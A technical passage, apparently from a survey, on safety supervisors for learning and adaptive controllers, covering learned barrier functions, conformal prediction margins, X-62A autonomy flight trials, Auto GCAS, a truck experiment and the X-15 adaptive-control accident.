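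When verification is infeasible, random testing gives a weaker result. If tests of a million randomly drawn states find no failures, then with 95% confidence at most about three states in a million would fail. This bound may not hold for the states a machine visits in operation, because those aren't drawn at random.

### Supervising from camera images

For a robot that handles soft objects, even the list of state variables is unclear. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its learned controller works directly from two cameras and the gripper's position, and the supervisor uses the same inputs.

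The supervisor starts with a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z will change after a given action. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled". From these labels, a second network learns a margin function ℓ(z), which is positive for safe images and negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates the reachability value

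V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(next z)}

where the maximum runs over the available actions. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, V measures how far from failure the robot can stay, and here it takes the place of h in the discrete-time barrier condition.

Earlier supervisors of this type switched to a fallback controller when V became too small. Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons why the same learned values don't work well for correcting a command. The first is that yes-or-no labels produce a margin function ℓ that jumps at the edge of failure and is nearly flat everywhere else, so V is almost the same for a slightly risky action as for a safe one until the last moment. They proved that limiting the steepness of ℓ also limits that of V, under mild conditions on the dynamics, and added a penalty on steep gradients to the training. This needs no extra labels, and it cut the largest single-step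 jump in the margin by 86% in their simulation. The second reason is that a fallback controller that avoids spills by never grasping the bag generates no data about grasping, which the supervisor has to judge, so they took half the training runs from a controller that attempts the task.

The supervisor samples actions instead of solving a quadratic program. It discards those that fail the condition and sends the remaining action closest to the nominal one. It can check 7,600 samples in about 10 milliseconds. If none passes, the fallback takes over.

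In a simulation of a car steering between two obstacles, the unsupervised controller avoided a collision in 41% of 100 runs. With the new margin function, both a switching supervisor and a correcting supervisor raised this to 100%, and the correcting supervisor's average correction was 45% smaller than the switching supervisor's. The table shows the results for the real arm, from 20 trials at each of three starting positions.

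| Supervisor | Spilled (%) | Never lifted the bag (%) | Lifted it safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Correcting | 0 | 20 | 80 |

With the switching supervisor, the robot never lifted the bag in the attempts that would otherwise have ended in a spill. Correcting the command instead made most of those attempts succeed. There is no formal guarantee, and Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned representation, dynamics and values rule one out. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of about 5% in the same three set-ups, and they are weaker evidence about a new bag or different lighting.

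### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction can put a margin around the output of any predictor, even a neural network that nobody understands. The supervisor records n past prediction errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate p, it uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 recorded errors and a miss rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error, and the next error has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than that.

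If the order of the errors carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is within the margin. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It is much weaker than the assumptions behind the Gaussian process because it requires nothing about smoothness or the shape of the noise. But it fails when a car drives from a dry road onto a wet one, because the recent errors then differ systematically from the old ones.

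Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all situations. If the car spends 5% of its time close to obstacles and the margin always fails there, the overall rate is still 90% as long as the margin holds 94.7% of the time elsewhere. The 90% also applies to a single prediction, and a supervisor might make 100 every second.

### Neural Barriers in the wind

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, combine a learned plant model with conformal margins. A small neural network estimates the residual, which is the difference between the plant's actual motion and its nominal equations. Three processes run side by side:

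- Training produces a new version of the network about twice a second from the most recent data.
- Ten times a second, conformal prediction computes a margin D from the errors that the current version has made since it came into use, giving recent errors more weight.
- A hundred times a second, the controller finds the closest command that satisfies a layered barrier condition for every residual within D of the network's estimate.

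The result is a robust barrier whose range moves and changes width. A poor network makes large errors, which make the supervisor cautious, and the margin shrinks as the network improves. No data has to be collected before the first flight.

One difficulty is that nobody can measure the true residual, so the error in the estimate is unknown as well. Pan and colleagues offer two solutions. The simpler one estimates the residual from the change between successive measurements, and the margin is then only as good as that estimate. The other uses the error in the predicted state, which the supervisor can measure. If q is the conformal margin for that error, at half the permitted miss rate, their theorem gives

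D = (L₁l₁ + L₂l₂)/2 + (L₂ + 2)q

L₁ bounds how steeply the true residual changes with the state, and L₂ does the same for the learned residual. The constants l₁ and l₂ bound how fast the real and predicted states move, respectively. Engineers can enforce L₂ when they train the network, but they have to assume L₁ because it is a property of the unknown disturbance.

Pan and colleagues describe the result as safety at all times with a chosen probability, but the theorem bounds the residual at only one moment. Forward invariance needs the bound to hold throughout the flight, so a 90% margin does not mean that 90% of flights are safe. Giving recent errors more weight reduces the harm from changing conditions but does not remove it. Coverage can still fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the data have drifted, and their statement omits this loss. However, a missed bound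 rarely means an accident, because the supervisor allows for the worst residual in the range and the machine usually has distance to spare.

The simulations support this. A point robot had to follow a circle that lay entirely inside a spherical obstacle, so the supervisor had to intervene constantly, while an unknown force alternately pulled the robot in and pushed it away. The target coverage was only 60%, and measured coverage across all the tests with the simpler margin was between 57% and 82%, yet the robot never entered an obstacle. With a carefully tuned robust adaptive barrier, the robot spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle under the same alternating force. After 20 seconds of learning, Neural Barriers kept the robot 0.18 metres from the surface on average, compared with 1.61 metres for a robust barrier. With the margin from the theorem, though, the distance was 2.71 metres,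 which made the version with the proof more cautious than the robust barrier it was supposed to improve on.

In the flight tests, a 38-gram Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight past two obstacles while three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The target coverage was 90%. The figures are averages over five flights with each supervisor.

| Supervisor | Time in violation (%) | Lowest h | Average distance from the boundary (m) |
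|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Robust adaptive, constant disturbance model | 53.01 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Robust adaptive, position-dependent model | 53.14 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Neural Barriers, after 4 seconds of data | 1.43 | −0.23 | 0.18 |
| Neural Barriers, after 20 seconds of data | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Neural Barriers, trained on one earlier flight | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Neural Barriers, trained on two earlier flights | 1.38 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

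Neural Barriers did far better than the robust adaptive supervisors, which could not represent the wind. Compared with the robust supervisor, it let the drone fly about 10 centimetres closer to the obstacles on average, but the drone broke the limit between 6 and 24 times as much. The version that started learning after 4 seconds had the deepest violation of all. The drone came about 12 centimetres too close, if h is the squared distance minus the squared limit, as in the simulations.

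These flights used the simpler margin, so the theorem doesn't cover them. More training data did not reliably help. The version trained on two flights flew closest to the obstacles and violated the limit for more than three times as long as the version trained on one.

### A bound on the long-run average

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way to do without exchangeability in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the permitted miss rate after each prediction. Let p be the target, p_t the rate used at step t, and err_t equal 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. The update is

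p_{t+1} = p_t + η(p − err_t)

where η is a step size. Every miss lowers p_t, which widens the next margin. Every success raises it slightly, which narrows the margin. If p_t falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction can't miss.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the resulting bound. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from p by at most

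(max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + η)/(Tη)

The result holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. The proof only adds up the updates. The differences p − err_t sum to the total change in p_t divided by η, and p_t can never move far outside [0, 1].

With a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, the bound is 96/T. The average miss rate may still be 9.6 percentage points from the target after 1,000 steps, and about 1 point after 10,000. Most of this allowance is for harmless errors, where the margins are too wide and misses are too rare. By the same sum, the number of misses can exceed the target number by at most six, however long the run.

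The bound limits how often the supervisor misses, but not when. With a target of 5%, the supervisor may miss about 500 times in 10,000 steps, and some of those misses could come at the worst moment. The car in the example has 10 metres to spare at 20 m/s, and its supervisor runs ten times a second. Starting from a level of 0.05, the update rule permits six misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. If the supervisor lets the car hold its speed during those steps, the car uses up 12 metres and can no longer stop in time, even if there are no misses in the other 9,994 steps.

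A period without misses allows a longer run of misses afterward. After 200 steps without a miss (20 seconds of uneventful driving), the level has risen to 0.15, the margin is narrower, and the rule permits 16 misses in a row. Misses also tend to cluster because predictions fail when conditions change. A patch of ice produces a run of bad predictions just when the car needs good ones, and each of these misses counts the same in the average as a miss on an empty road.

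### Robots with hidden changes

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use adaptive conformal margins for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k on a million recorded steps. During operation, the supervisor predicts the next state as

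b₁g₁(x, u) + … + b_kg_k(x, u)

and only adjusts the coefficients b, by a least-squares fit to recent movements. The networks themselves stay frozen. What the supervisor learns in service is therefore a short list of numbers in a fixed formula, much like the unknown parameters of an adaptive barrier.

The supervisor does nothing when the robot is far from hazards. Near them, it samples several commands from the learned controller, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted clearance exceeds the conformal margin. It then picks one of the best at random. If none passes, it sends the command with the highest score, so the robot may carry out a command the supervisor has classified as unsafe.

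Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run fraction of unsafe steps is at most p + ε(1 − p), where p is the miss rate of the margin and ε is the fraction of steps at which no command passes the check. They set p to 2%, so if no command passed the check at 5% of steps, the bound would be 6.9%. The theorem doesn't limit ε. It also assumes that each prediction stays within the margin with probability 1 − p, but the adaptive method only controls the average miss rate. The hidden parameters must stay constant within an episode, and the supervisor doesn't apply the conformal margin during the first 100 steps, while it collects errors.

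The experiments covered two robots and four tasks, and also added a training term that steers the controller away from unsafe actions. In one set of comparisons, the base controller violated the safety constraints in 0.60% to 2.50% of steps, depending on the task. With the supervisor and the extra term, it did so in 0.50% to 2.65%. When the point-shaped robot had to press a button, the base controller's violation rate was 1.69%, and the supervised versions ranged from 1.58% to 2.43% depending on how many commands the supervisor sampled. Sampling more didn't consistently help, which Kwon and colleagues attributed to chance and large prediction errors. In tests with more obstacles and parameters outside the training range, the combined method kept a good balance of reward and safety on all four tasks, although it had to infer the hidden parameters while its competitors received them directly.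 Running time increased by 5% to 45%.

### Adjusting the moment of switching

Huriot and colleagues apply adaptive conformal inference to a switching supervisor that works from images and uses a learned reachability value like the one in the bag experiment. The usual rule switches to the fallback when the predicted value of the nominal action falls below a fixed threshold, but that rule goes wrong where the value network had little training data. Their method, ACoFi, adds a conformal margin to the threshold. After every step, the supervisor compares the value it predicted with the value it computes from the new image. If the prediction was too high by more than the margin, the step counts as a miss and the next margin tends to grow. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

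Huriot and colleagues prove a soft guarantee that, in the long run, nominal actions lead to a learned value below the threshold in at most a fraction p of steps. The guarantee compares one output of the value network with a later output of the same network, so an obstacle that the network misses both times doesn't count as an error. The theorem also doesn't show that the fallback is safe. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value correlate with real danger, and the theorem applies to real safety only if that assumption holds.

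ACoFi was tested in simulation on a car with two obstacles (16 runs per setting) and on the CarGoal benchmark (25 runs), where a vehicle drives to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run at which the learned value was too low.

| Test | No supervisor | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
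| Car, random steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, random speed errors | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal, target miss rate 0.2 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| CarGoal, target miss rate 0.1 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

The car runs lasted about 600 steps and the CarGoal runs 1,000. ACoFi did better than the fixed threshold every time, and its rates were far below the theorem's 20% limit. But these rates are based on the value network's output, not on collisions. Supervision also sharply reduced performance on CarGoal, where the vehicle reached 5.9 goals per run without a supervisor, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

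### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is the worst-case one, under which h never falls below zero for any plant or disturbance that the assumptions allow. The second strongest is high probability over a run, where the chance of h ever falling below zero during the run is at most p. A probability for each separate prediction ranks third, above an average over time, because the designer can turn it into a guarantee for a run by adding up the chances of a miss, if they are small enough. An average over time is the weakest, since it limits the fraction of bad steps but allows a crash in any single run.

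| Supervisor | Strength | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified neural barrier | Worst case | The solver's equations match the plant |
| Gaussian-process barrier | High probability over a run | Known limit on the function's roughness, no change over time |
| Pan and colleagues, with the theorem's margin | Probability at each moment | Known limits on steepness, little drift in the errors |
| Kwon and colleagues | Average over time | Calibrated prediction errors, a safe command usually available |
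| Huriot and colleagues | Average over time | Learned value reflects real danger |
| Nakamura and colleagues | None | |

At 100 predictions a second, a supervisor makes 360,000 predictions an hour, and a 10% miss rate allows 36,000 misses. If the miss probabilities are added up over an hour, each can be at most about 3 in 10¹⁵ for the total to meet the one-in-a-billion figure that Hobbs and colleagues cite for commercial aviation. Conformal prediction needs more than 10¹⁴ recorded prediction errors to provide a finite margin at that level, and collecting them at 100 a second would take over 100,000 years.

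The ranking does not account for whether the assumptions are true. A worst-case guarantee that assumes brake effectiveness between 0.6 and 1 does not hold on ice, where effectiveness can fall below 0.6, but a learned margin might widen after the first few bad predictions. A designer can combine the two by applying the learned margin only where it is more cautious than the fixed worst case. The worst-case proof then holds even if the learning fails, as long as some command still satisfies both conditions. But learning was meant to let the system fly closer to the wall or brake later than the fixed supervisor allows, and this design never permits that.

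## What have trials on aircraft and road vehicles shown?

Supervisors that adapt or learn have so far run on palm-sized drones, robot arms, small race cars and simulators. Engineers have also tried supervisors on full-size aircraft and a truck, but each trial included only some of the parts that a learning controller under a certified supervisor would need.

| Trial | Vehicle | Supervisor | Main controller | Change during operation |
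|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, since 2014 | F-16s in service | Switching, no barrier function | Human pilot | None |
| Dogfights, 2022 to 2023 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Safety trips and safety pilots, no barrier function | Learned | None in the air; engineers changed the software between flights |
| Fixed-wing study, 2024 | Simulated aircraft | Barrier function | Conventional, with a neural network in one test | None |
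| Guardrails, flown in 2024 | X-62A | Barrier function that blends in a fallback | Human pilot | None |
| Truck experiments | Full-size truck | Barrier function with a margin for disturbances | Designed by hand | None |

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. To prevent these accidents, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014.

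The system uses precise navigation data, a description of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the software waits until the last moment when it can still prevent the impact, then rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

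Auto GCAS is a switching supervisor. It passes the pilot's commands unchanged until the last moment and then replaces them with a fixed manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

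Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, so a supervisor that interrupted them needlessly would itself be a hazard. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The supervisor triggers late to meet the second requirement. Like a very large α in the car, a late trigger leaves little room for error in the map or in the aircraft's predicted performance.

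Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that before the system entered service, test crews at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries. That is about 11 an hour, so the crews must have been triggering them on purpose, and the figure doesn't measure how often the system intervenes needlessly in ordinary flying.

The Air Force's highest count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, published on the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In an earlier article, the laboratory reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated that figure in December 2026 while announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские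 F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

These counts aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which would also require flight hours and the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The research laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. The record does show that an air force will let software take control of an aircraft from its pilot in routine service, provided that the software does so rarely and for one well-defined reason.

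### Learned agents in dogfights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In early December 2022, developers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded learned controllers ("agents") into it and flew them several times over a few days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme went from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years.

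The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory said who had won.

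Edwards Air Force Base puts the changes to flight-critical software at over 100,000 lines across the 21 flights, or about 5,000 lines per flight. The flights took place in three test windows, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says that the teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory describes flying the agents, updating them from the flight data, and flying the new versions within hours. People made these changes on the ground, so they are not in-service learning. The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much an agent changed, because retraining can replace every parameter of a neural network without altering a line of code.

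Several safeguards protected the aircraft while its software changed so quickly. Safety trips cut off the experimental software when the aircraft passes a set limit. A safety pilot is always aboard when the jet flies autonomously, and FlightGlobal reports that the two safety pilots in the dogfights did not have to intervene. The agents also had to follow the safety rules of air combat training. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five rounds of a simulated contest, but its developers had not yet trained it to obey those rules.

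The laboratory's official credits the design of the safety trips with allowing such rapid updates without airworthiness or safety problems. This is a practical example of the main argument for a supervisor. But safety also depended on trained pilots who were ready to take over, and an aircraft in routine autonomous service wouldn't have them. Without counts of how often each version of the software set off a safety trip, outsiders also can't tell whether an update brought the aircraft closer to its limits.

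Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a later mock engagement, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The aircraft then entered an upgrade program, which Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*. In a separate project, Lockheed Martin tested software for evading missiles, and its engineers corrected and reloaded the code within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026).

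DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. A parallel project put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested what the Air Force Test Center calls enhanced safety rules, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operator. This is close to the arrangement a certified supervisor would need, but the announcements give no figures for interventions or violations.

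### Why a barrier function for an aircraft must include roll

The car in the earlier examples can only speed up or brake. An aeroplane can also pitch and roll, and it has to roll before it can turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) shows in simulation what happens if the barrier function leaves this out.

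Their model has seven state variables (three for position, three for orientation, and speed) and three commands: forward acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate. The turning rate is

R = (g/V) sin φ cos θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, V the speed, φ the roll angle and θ the pitch angle. With level wings φ is zero, and the aircraft flies straight.

Let h_p be the distance to a geofence, a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross. No command changes this distance directly, so the researchers first add a layer, as with the car's distance to the lorry:

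h_e = h_p + ḣ_p/γ

The rate of change of h_e depends on acceleration and pitch rate but not on roll rate, because rolling affects the direction of flight only through the turning rate. A supervisor that uses h_e therefore never commands a roll. This did no harm in a simulated encounter with another aircraft, which the supervisor avoided by making the aeroplane accelerate and climb. When the aeroplane headed straight for a vertical geofence, however, the supervisor slowed it to a stop in mid-air. The barrier condition held throughout, because the equations contain no minimum flying speed.

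Molnar and colleagues solve the problem with a method called backstepping. They calculate the turning rate R_s that would keep the aircraft safe and subtract a penalty for any difference between it and the actual rate:

h_b = h_e − (R_s − R)²/(2μ)

where μ is a positive constant. Since the penalty is never negative, keeping h_b at zero or above does the same for h_e. Rolling changes R, so the roll rate now appears in the barrier condition, and the supervisor can use it to turn the aircraft.

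In the main test, the aircraft flew at 161 m/s (580 km/h), and another aircraft approached from the right, on course for a collision after 25 seconds. A geofence with two flat boundaries lay beyond it. The supervisor made the aircraft speed up, climb and turn left to avoid the collision, then turn right and fly along the geofence. The aircraft stayed at least the required 30 metres from the other aircraft and 15 metres from the boundaries.

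The researchers merged the three limits into one barrier function with a smooth approximation of the minimum, as SAFTER does. The approximation never overstates the smallest of the three values, but with their settings it can understate it by up to 157 metres when all three are equal. That is far more than the 15 and 30 metres they required.

They also tried a supervisor that needs no model of how the aircraft rolls and pitches. It chooses a safe velocity, and the existing flight controller follows it. The safety proof requires the flight controller to correct velocity errors faster than the barrier function is allowed to decrease, and includes a margin for the remaining error. With the study's settings, an error of 10 m/s takes up at least 83 metres of margin. This supervisor also prevented the collision and respected the geofence, but it produced larger control commands than the backstepping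 version.

The last test simulated the X-62A with a detailed model built from flight data. The nominal controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The barrier function supervisor steered the simulated jet around another aircraft, although it used much simpler equations than the simulation. The test covered only one collision scenario, and the network's parameters stayed fixed.

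The proofs in this study don't cover the limited strength of the engine and control surfaces. The detailed simulation stops if the aircraft exceeds its limits, such as those on g-force and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and the researchers kept the aircraft within them by tuning the supervisor's parameters. They name backup manoeuvres as the way to include such limits in the proofs.

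### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used such a manoeuvre on the real X-62A. Their supervisor, Guardrails, was to their knowledge the first based on a control barrier function to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI agents, but in these flights it supervised a human, who deliberately tried to break the limits.

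The supervisor computes h as a backup barrier function does, with a level turn through 180 degrees as the fallback. The aircraft model has eight state variables, so Guardrails avoids computing the gradient of h and instead blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive constant that sets how close to the edge of the safe set the blending begins. Far inside the set, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge, where h = 0, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the fallback's command, which is enough to keep the safe set forward invariant.

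The blend isn't the closest safe command. Suppose the car has 10 metres to spare at 20 m/s, β is 0.1 per metre, and the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s². If the controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², λ is 0.37 and the car brakes at 1.2 m/s², whereas the quadratic program with α = 1 would have made it brake at 2.5 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the quadratic program doesn't change the command, but the blend increases the braking to 3.7 m/s². Blending therefore changes some commands that were already safe, but it takes much less computation.

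| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | One vertical boundary | Kept |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes despite the small excesses in load factor. The supervisor never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the command because its response is more complicated than the simple delay in the supervisor's equations. A slightly lower limit on the command or a better model could have prevented the excesses. The model mismatch was harmless, and it occurred on an undamaged aircraft that engineers know very well.

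In the altitude test λ always stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control even while pushing against the floor or the ceiling. The aircraft bounced as the supervisor's share of the control changed. A blend that took more control from the pilot would reduce the bouncing, but the team gave priority to the pilot's authority. The supervisor also began to intervene at the altitude floor earlier than the researchers would have liked.

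The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot flew towards the geofence while descending towards the altitude floor, and the supervisor banked the jet to 75 degrees to fly it along the boundary. An aircraft needs 3.9 g to stay level at that angle, so the 4 g limit left almost no margin. When the pilot later pulled up hard at the floor, the supervisor allowed the climb but held its command to 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes but never crossed the geofence or the floor.

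Some manoeuvres made the aircraft lose speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The simulated aeroplane that stopped in front of its geofence had the same weakness in an extreme form, because its supervisor enforced only the limits its designers had written down. The 14 successes in flight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% even if the tests had sampled flying conditions at random, which they didn't.

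### An automated truck

Molnar and colleagues say that barrier functions built from simplified models have worked on heavy-duty trucks. Anil Alan and co-authors, who developed the tunable version of input-to-state safety, tested a supervisor of this kind on a full-size automated truck following another vehicle. Neither the supervisor nor the hand-designed nominal controller adapted.

The truck's engine and brakes didn't deliver exactly the acceleration that the supervisor commanded, which undermined the guarantee of an ordinary barrier function. The researchers characterised the error and added an input-to-state safety term to compensate for it. This restored safety without reducing performance. As in the aircraft trials, the first problem to appear was an actuator that behaved differently from its equations. The remedy depends on engineers measuring the error beforehand, so it doesn't cover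 a sudden patch of ice or brakes that fail later.

### Learning in service remains untested

None of these trials put a controller that learns in service under a supervisor certified for routine operation. Auto GCAS is the only one of these supervisors in routine use, and it has rarely had to save an aircraft because human pilots nearly always avoid the ground without help. A learning controller might instead learn to follow the edge of the safe set for hours because that is the shortest route.

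The Guardrails pilot deliberately flew at the limits, but only for minutes. A learning algorithm can search much longer for behaviour that earns a reward without breaking a listed limit. If flying slowly near a geofence earned more reward, the algorithm could learn the kind of speed loss that the Guardrails supervisor didn't prevent. Tests with a hostile pilot show that the supervisor can handle bad commands, but not which gaps in the list of limits a learning algorithm would find over thousands of hours.

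The X-62A agents changed, but engineers could examine each new version before it flew, and a safety pilot could take over if the engineers had missed something. If a controller learned in service, the supervisor would have to provide that protection as soon as the parameters changed. To test whether it could, researchers would need to let the controller learn during flight and compare interventions and violations before and after each update.

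The flights and truck experiments also did not test a large, unexpected change in the plant, which is when adaptation is most useful. Small drones have flown under adaptive supervisors in strong artificial wind, and NASA has flown an F-15 with a neural network that adapted in flight to simulated damage, but neither involved a supervisor certified for routine service.

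## Why have adaptive controllers been so hard to certify?

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up in a dive over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft carried an early adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, and had flown dozens of times with it. An X-15 flew both in dense air, where its control surfaces were very effective, and above nearly all of the atmosphere, where they did almost nothing. No single gain (how strongly a controller reacts to an error) suited both. A high gain makes an aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered them, so it could stay near the highest usable setting without measuring the air density.

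On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. Adams drifted off his heading near the top of the flight, and the X-15 entered a spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive but high enough to recover. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation, which kept it from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching grew more violent until the loads exceeded 15 g and the airframe failed.

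The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. So the adaptive controller didn't start the accident, but it probably removed the last chance of surviving it. In simulations reported in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later type of adaptive controller with a stability proof handled a loss of control effectiveness that the modelled MH-96 could not. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018), a NASA presentation, gives the crash as an example of a controller failing to tolerate effects that its designers left out.

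### A correct proof and a slow actuator

By about 1980 theorists had stability proofs for a large class of adaptive controllers. Charles Rohrs and his co-authors then showed that a controller with such a proof could still become unstable if the real system had dynamics that its model left out. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) gives their counterexample in full, and it is small enough to work through.

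The designer believes that the plant's output y responds to the command u as

ẏ = −y + 2u

and wants it to behave like a reference model, ẏ_m = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the target. The controller sends u = pr − ky. If p = 1.5 and k = 1, the plant matches the model exactly, but the controller doesn't know these values and has to find them. It uses the error e = y − y_m to adjust both numbers:

dp/dt = −γer and dk/dt = γey

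where γ is the adaptation gain. To prove stability, take the quantity

V = e²/2 + [(p − 1.5)² + (k − 1)²]/γ

Differentiating gives V̇ = −3e², so V never grows. The error and both parameters stay bounded, and for a bounded target the error goes to zero. (V is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that a stable system can't increase.)

In the real plant, an actuator sits between the command and the output. It delivers v instead of u, where

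v̈ + 30v̇ + 229v = 229u

For slow commands, this is a lag of about 0.13 seconds. With k fixed at 1, the lag is harmless because the loop stays stable until k reaches 17. At k = 17, the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency, the real output lags the command by half a cycle, while the output in the designer's equation never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle.

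Rohrs and his co-authors set the target to a constant 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) to the measured output. The controller can't remove this oscillation, so it appears in both y and e, with amplitude A. It adds A²/2 to the average of the product ey. This contribution is positive whatever the controller does, and the rule for k keeps adding it up, so k grows. The other parameter, p, grows too, which keeps the average output close to the target. This growth is called parameter drift. A higher k also amplifies the oscillation, to A = 0.5/(1 − k/17), so the drift speeds up. When k passes 17, the loop becomes unstable and the output diverges. The output also diverged without any disturbance when the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second.

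The early stages look harmless. Suppose γ is 1 and k starts at 0.65. If we average over the sine wave, k grows sevenfold in 45 seconds and reaches 17 after about 80 seconds. But at 45 seconds the oscillation is only about a third larger, and the average output is within 3% of the target. An engineer who ended the test then would probably pass the controller.

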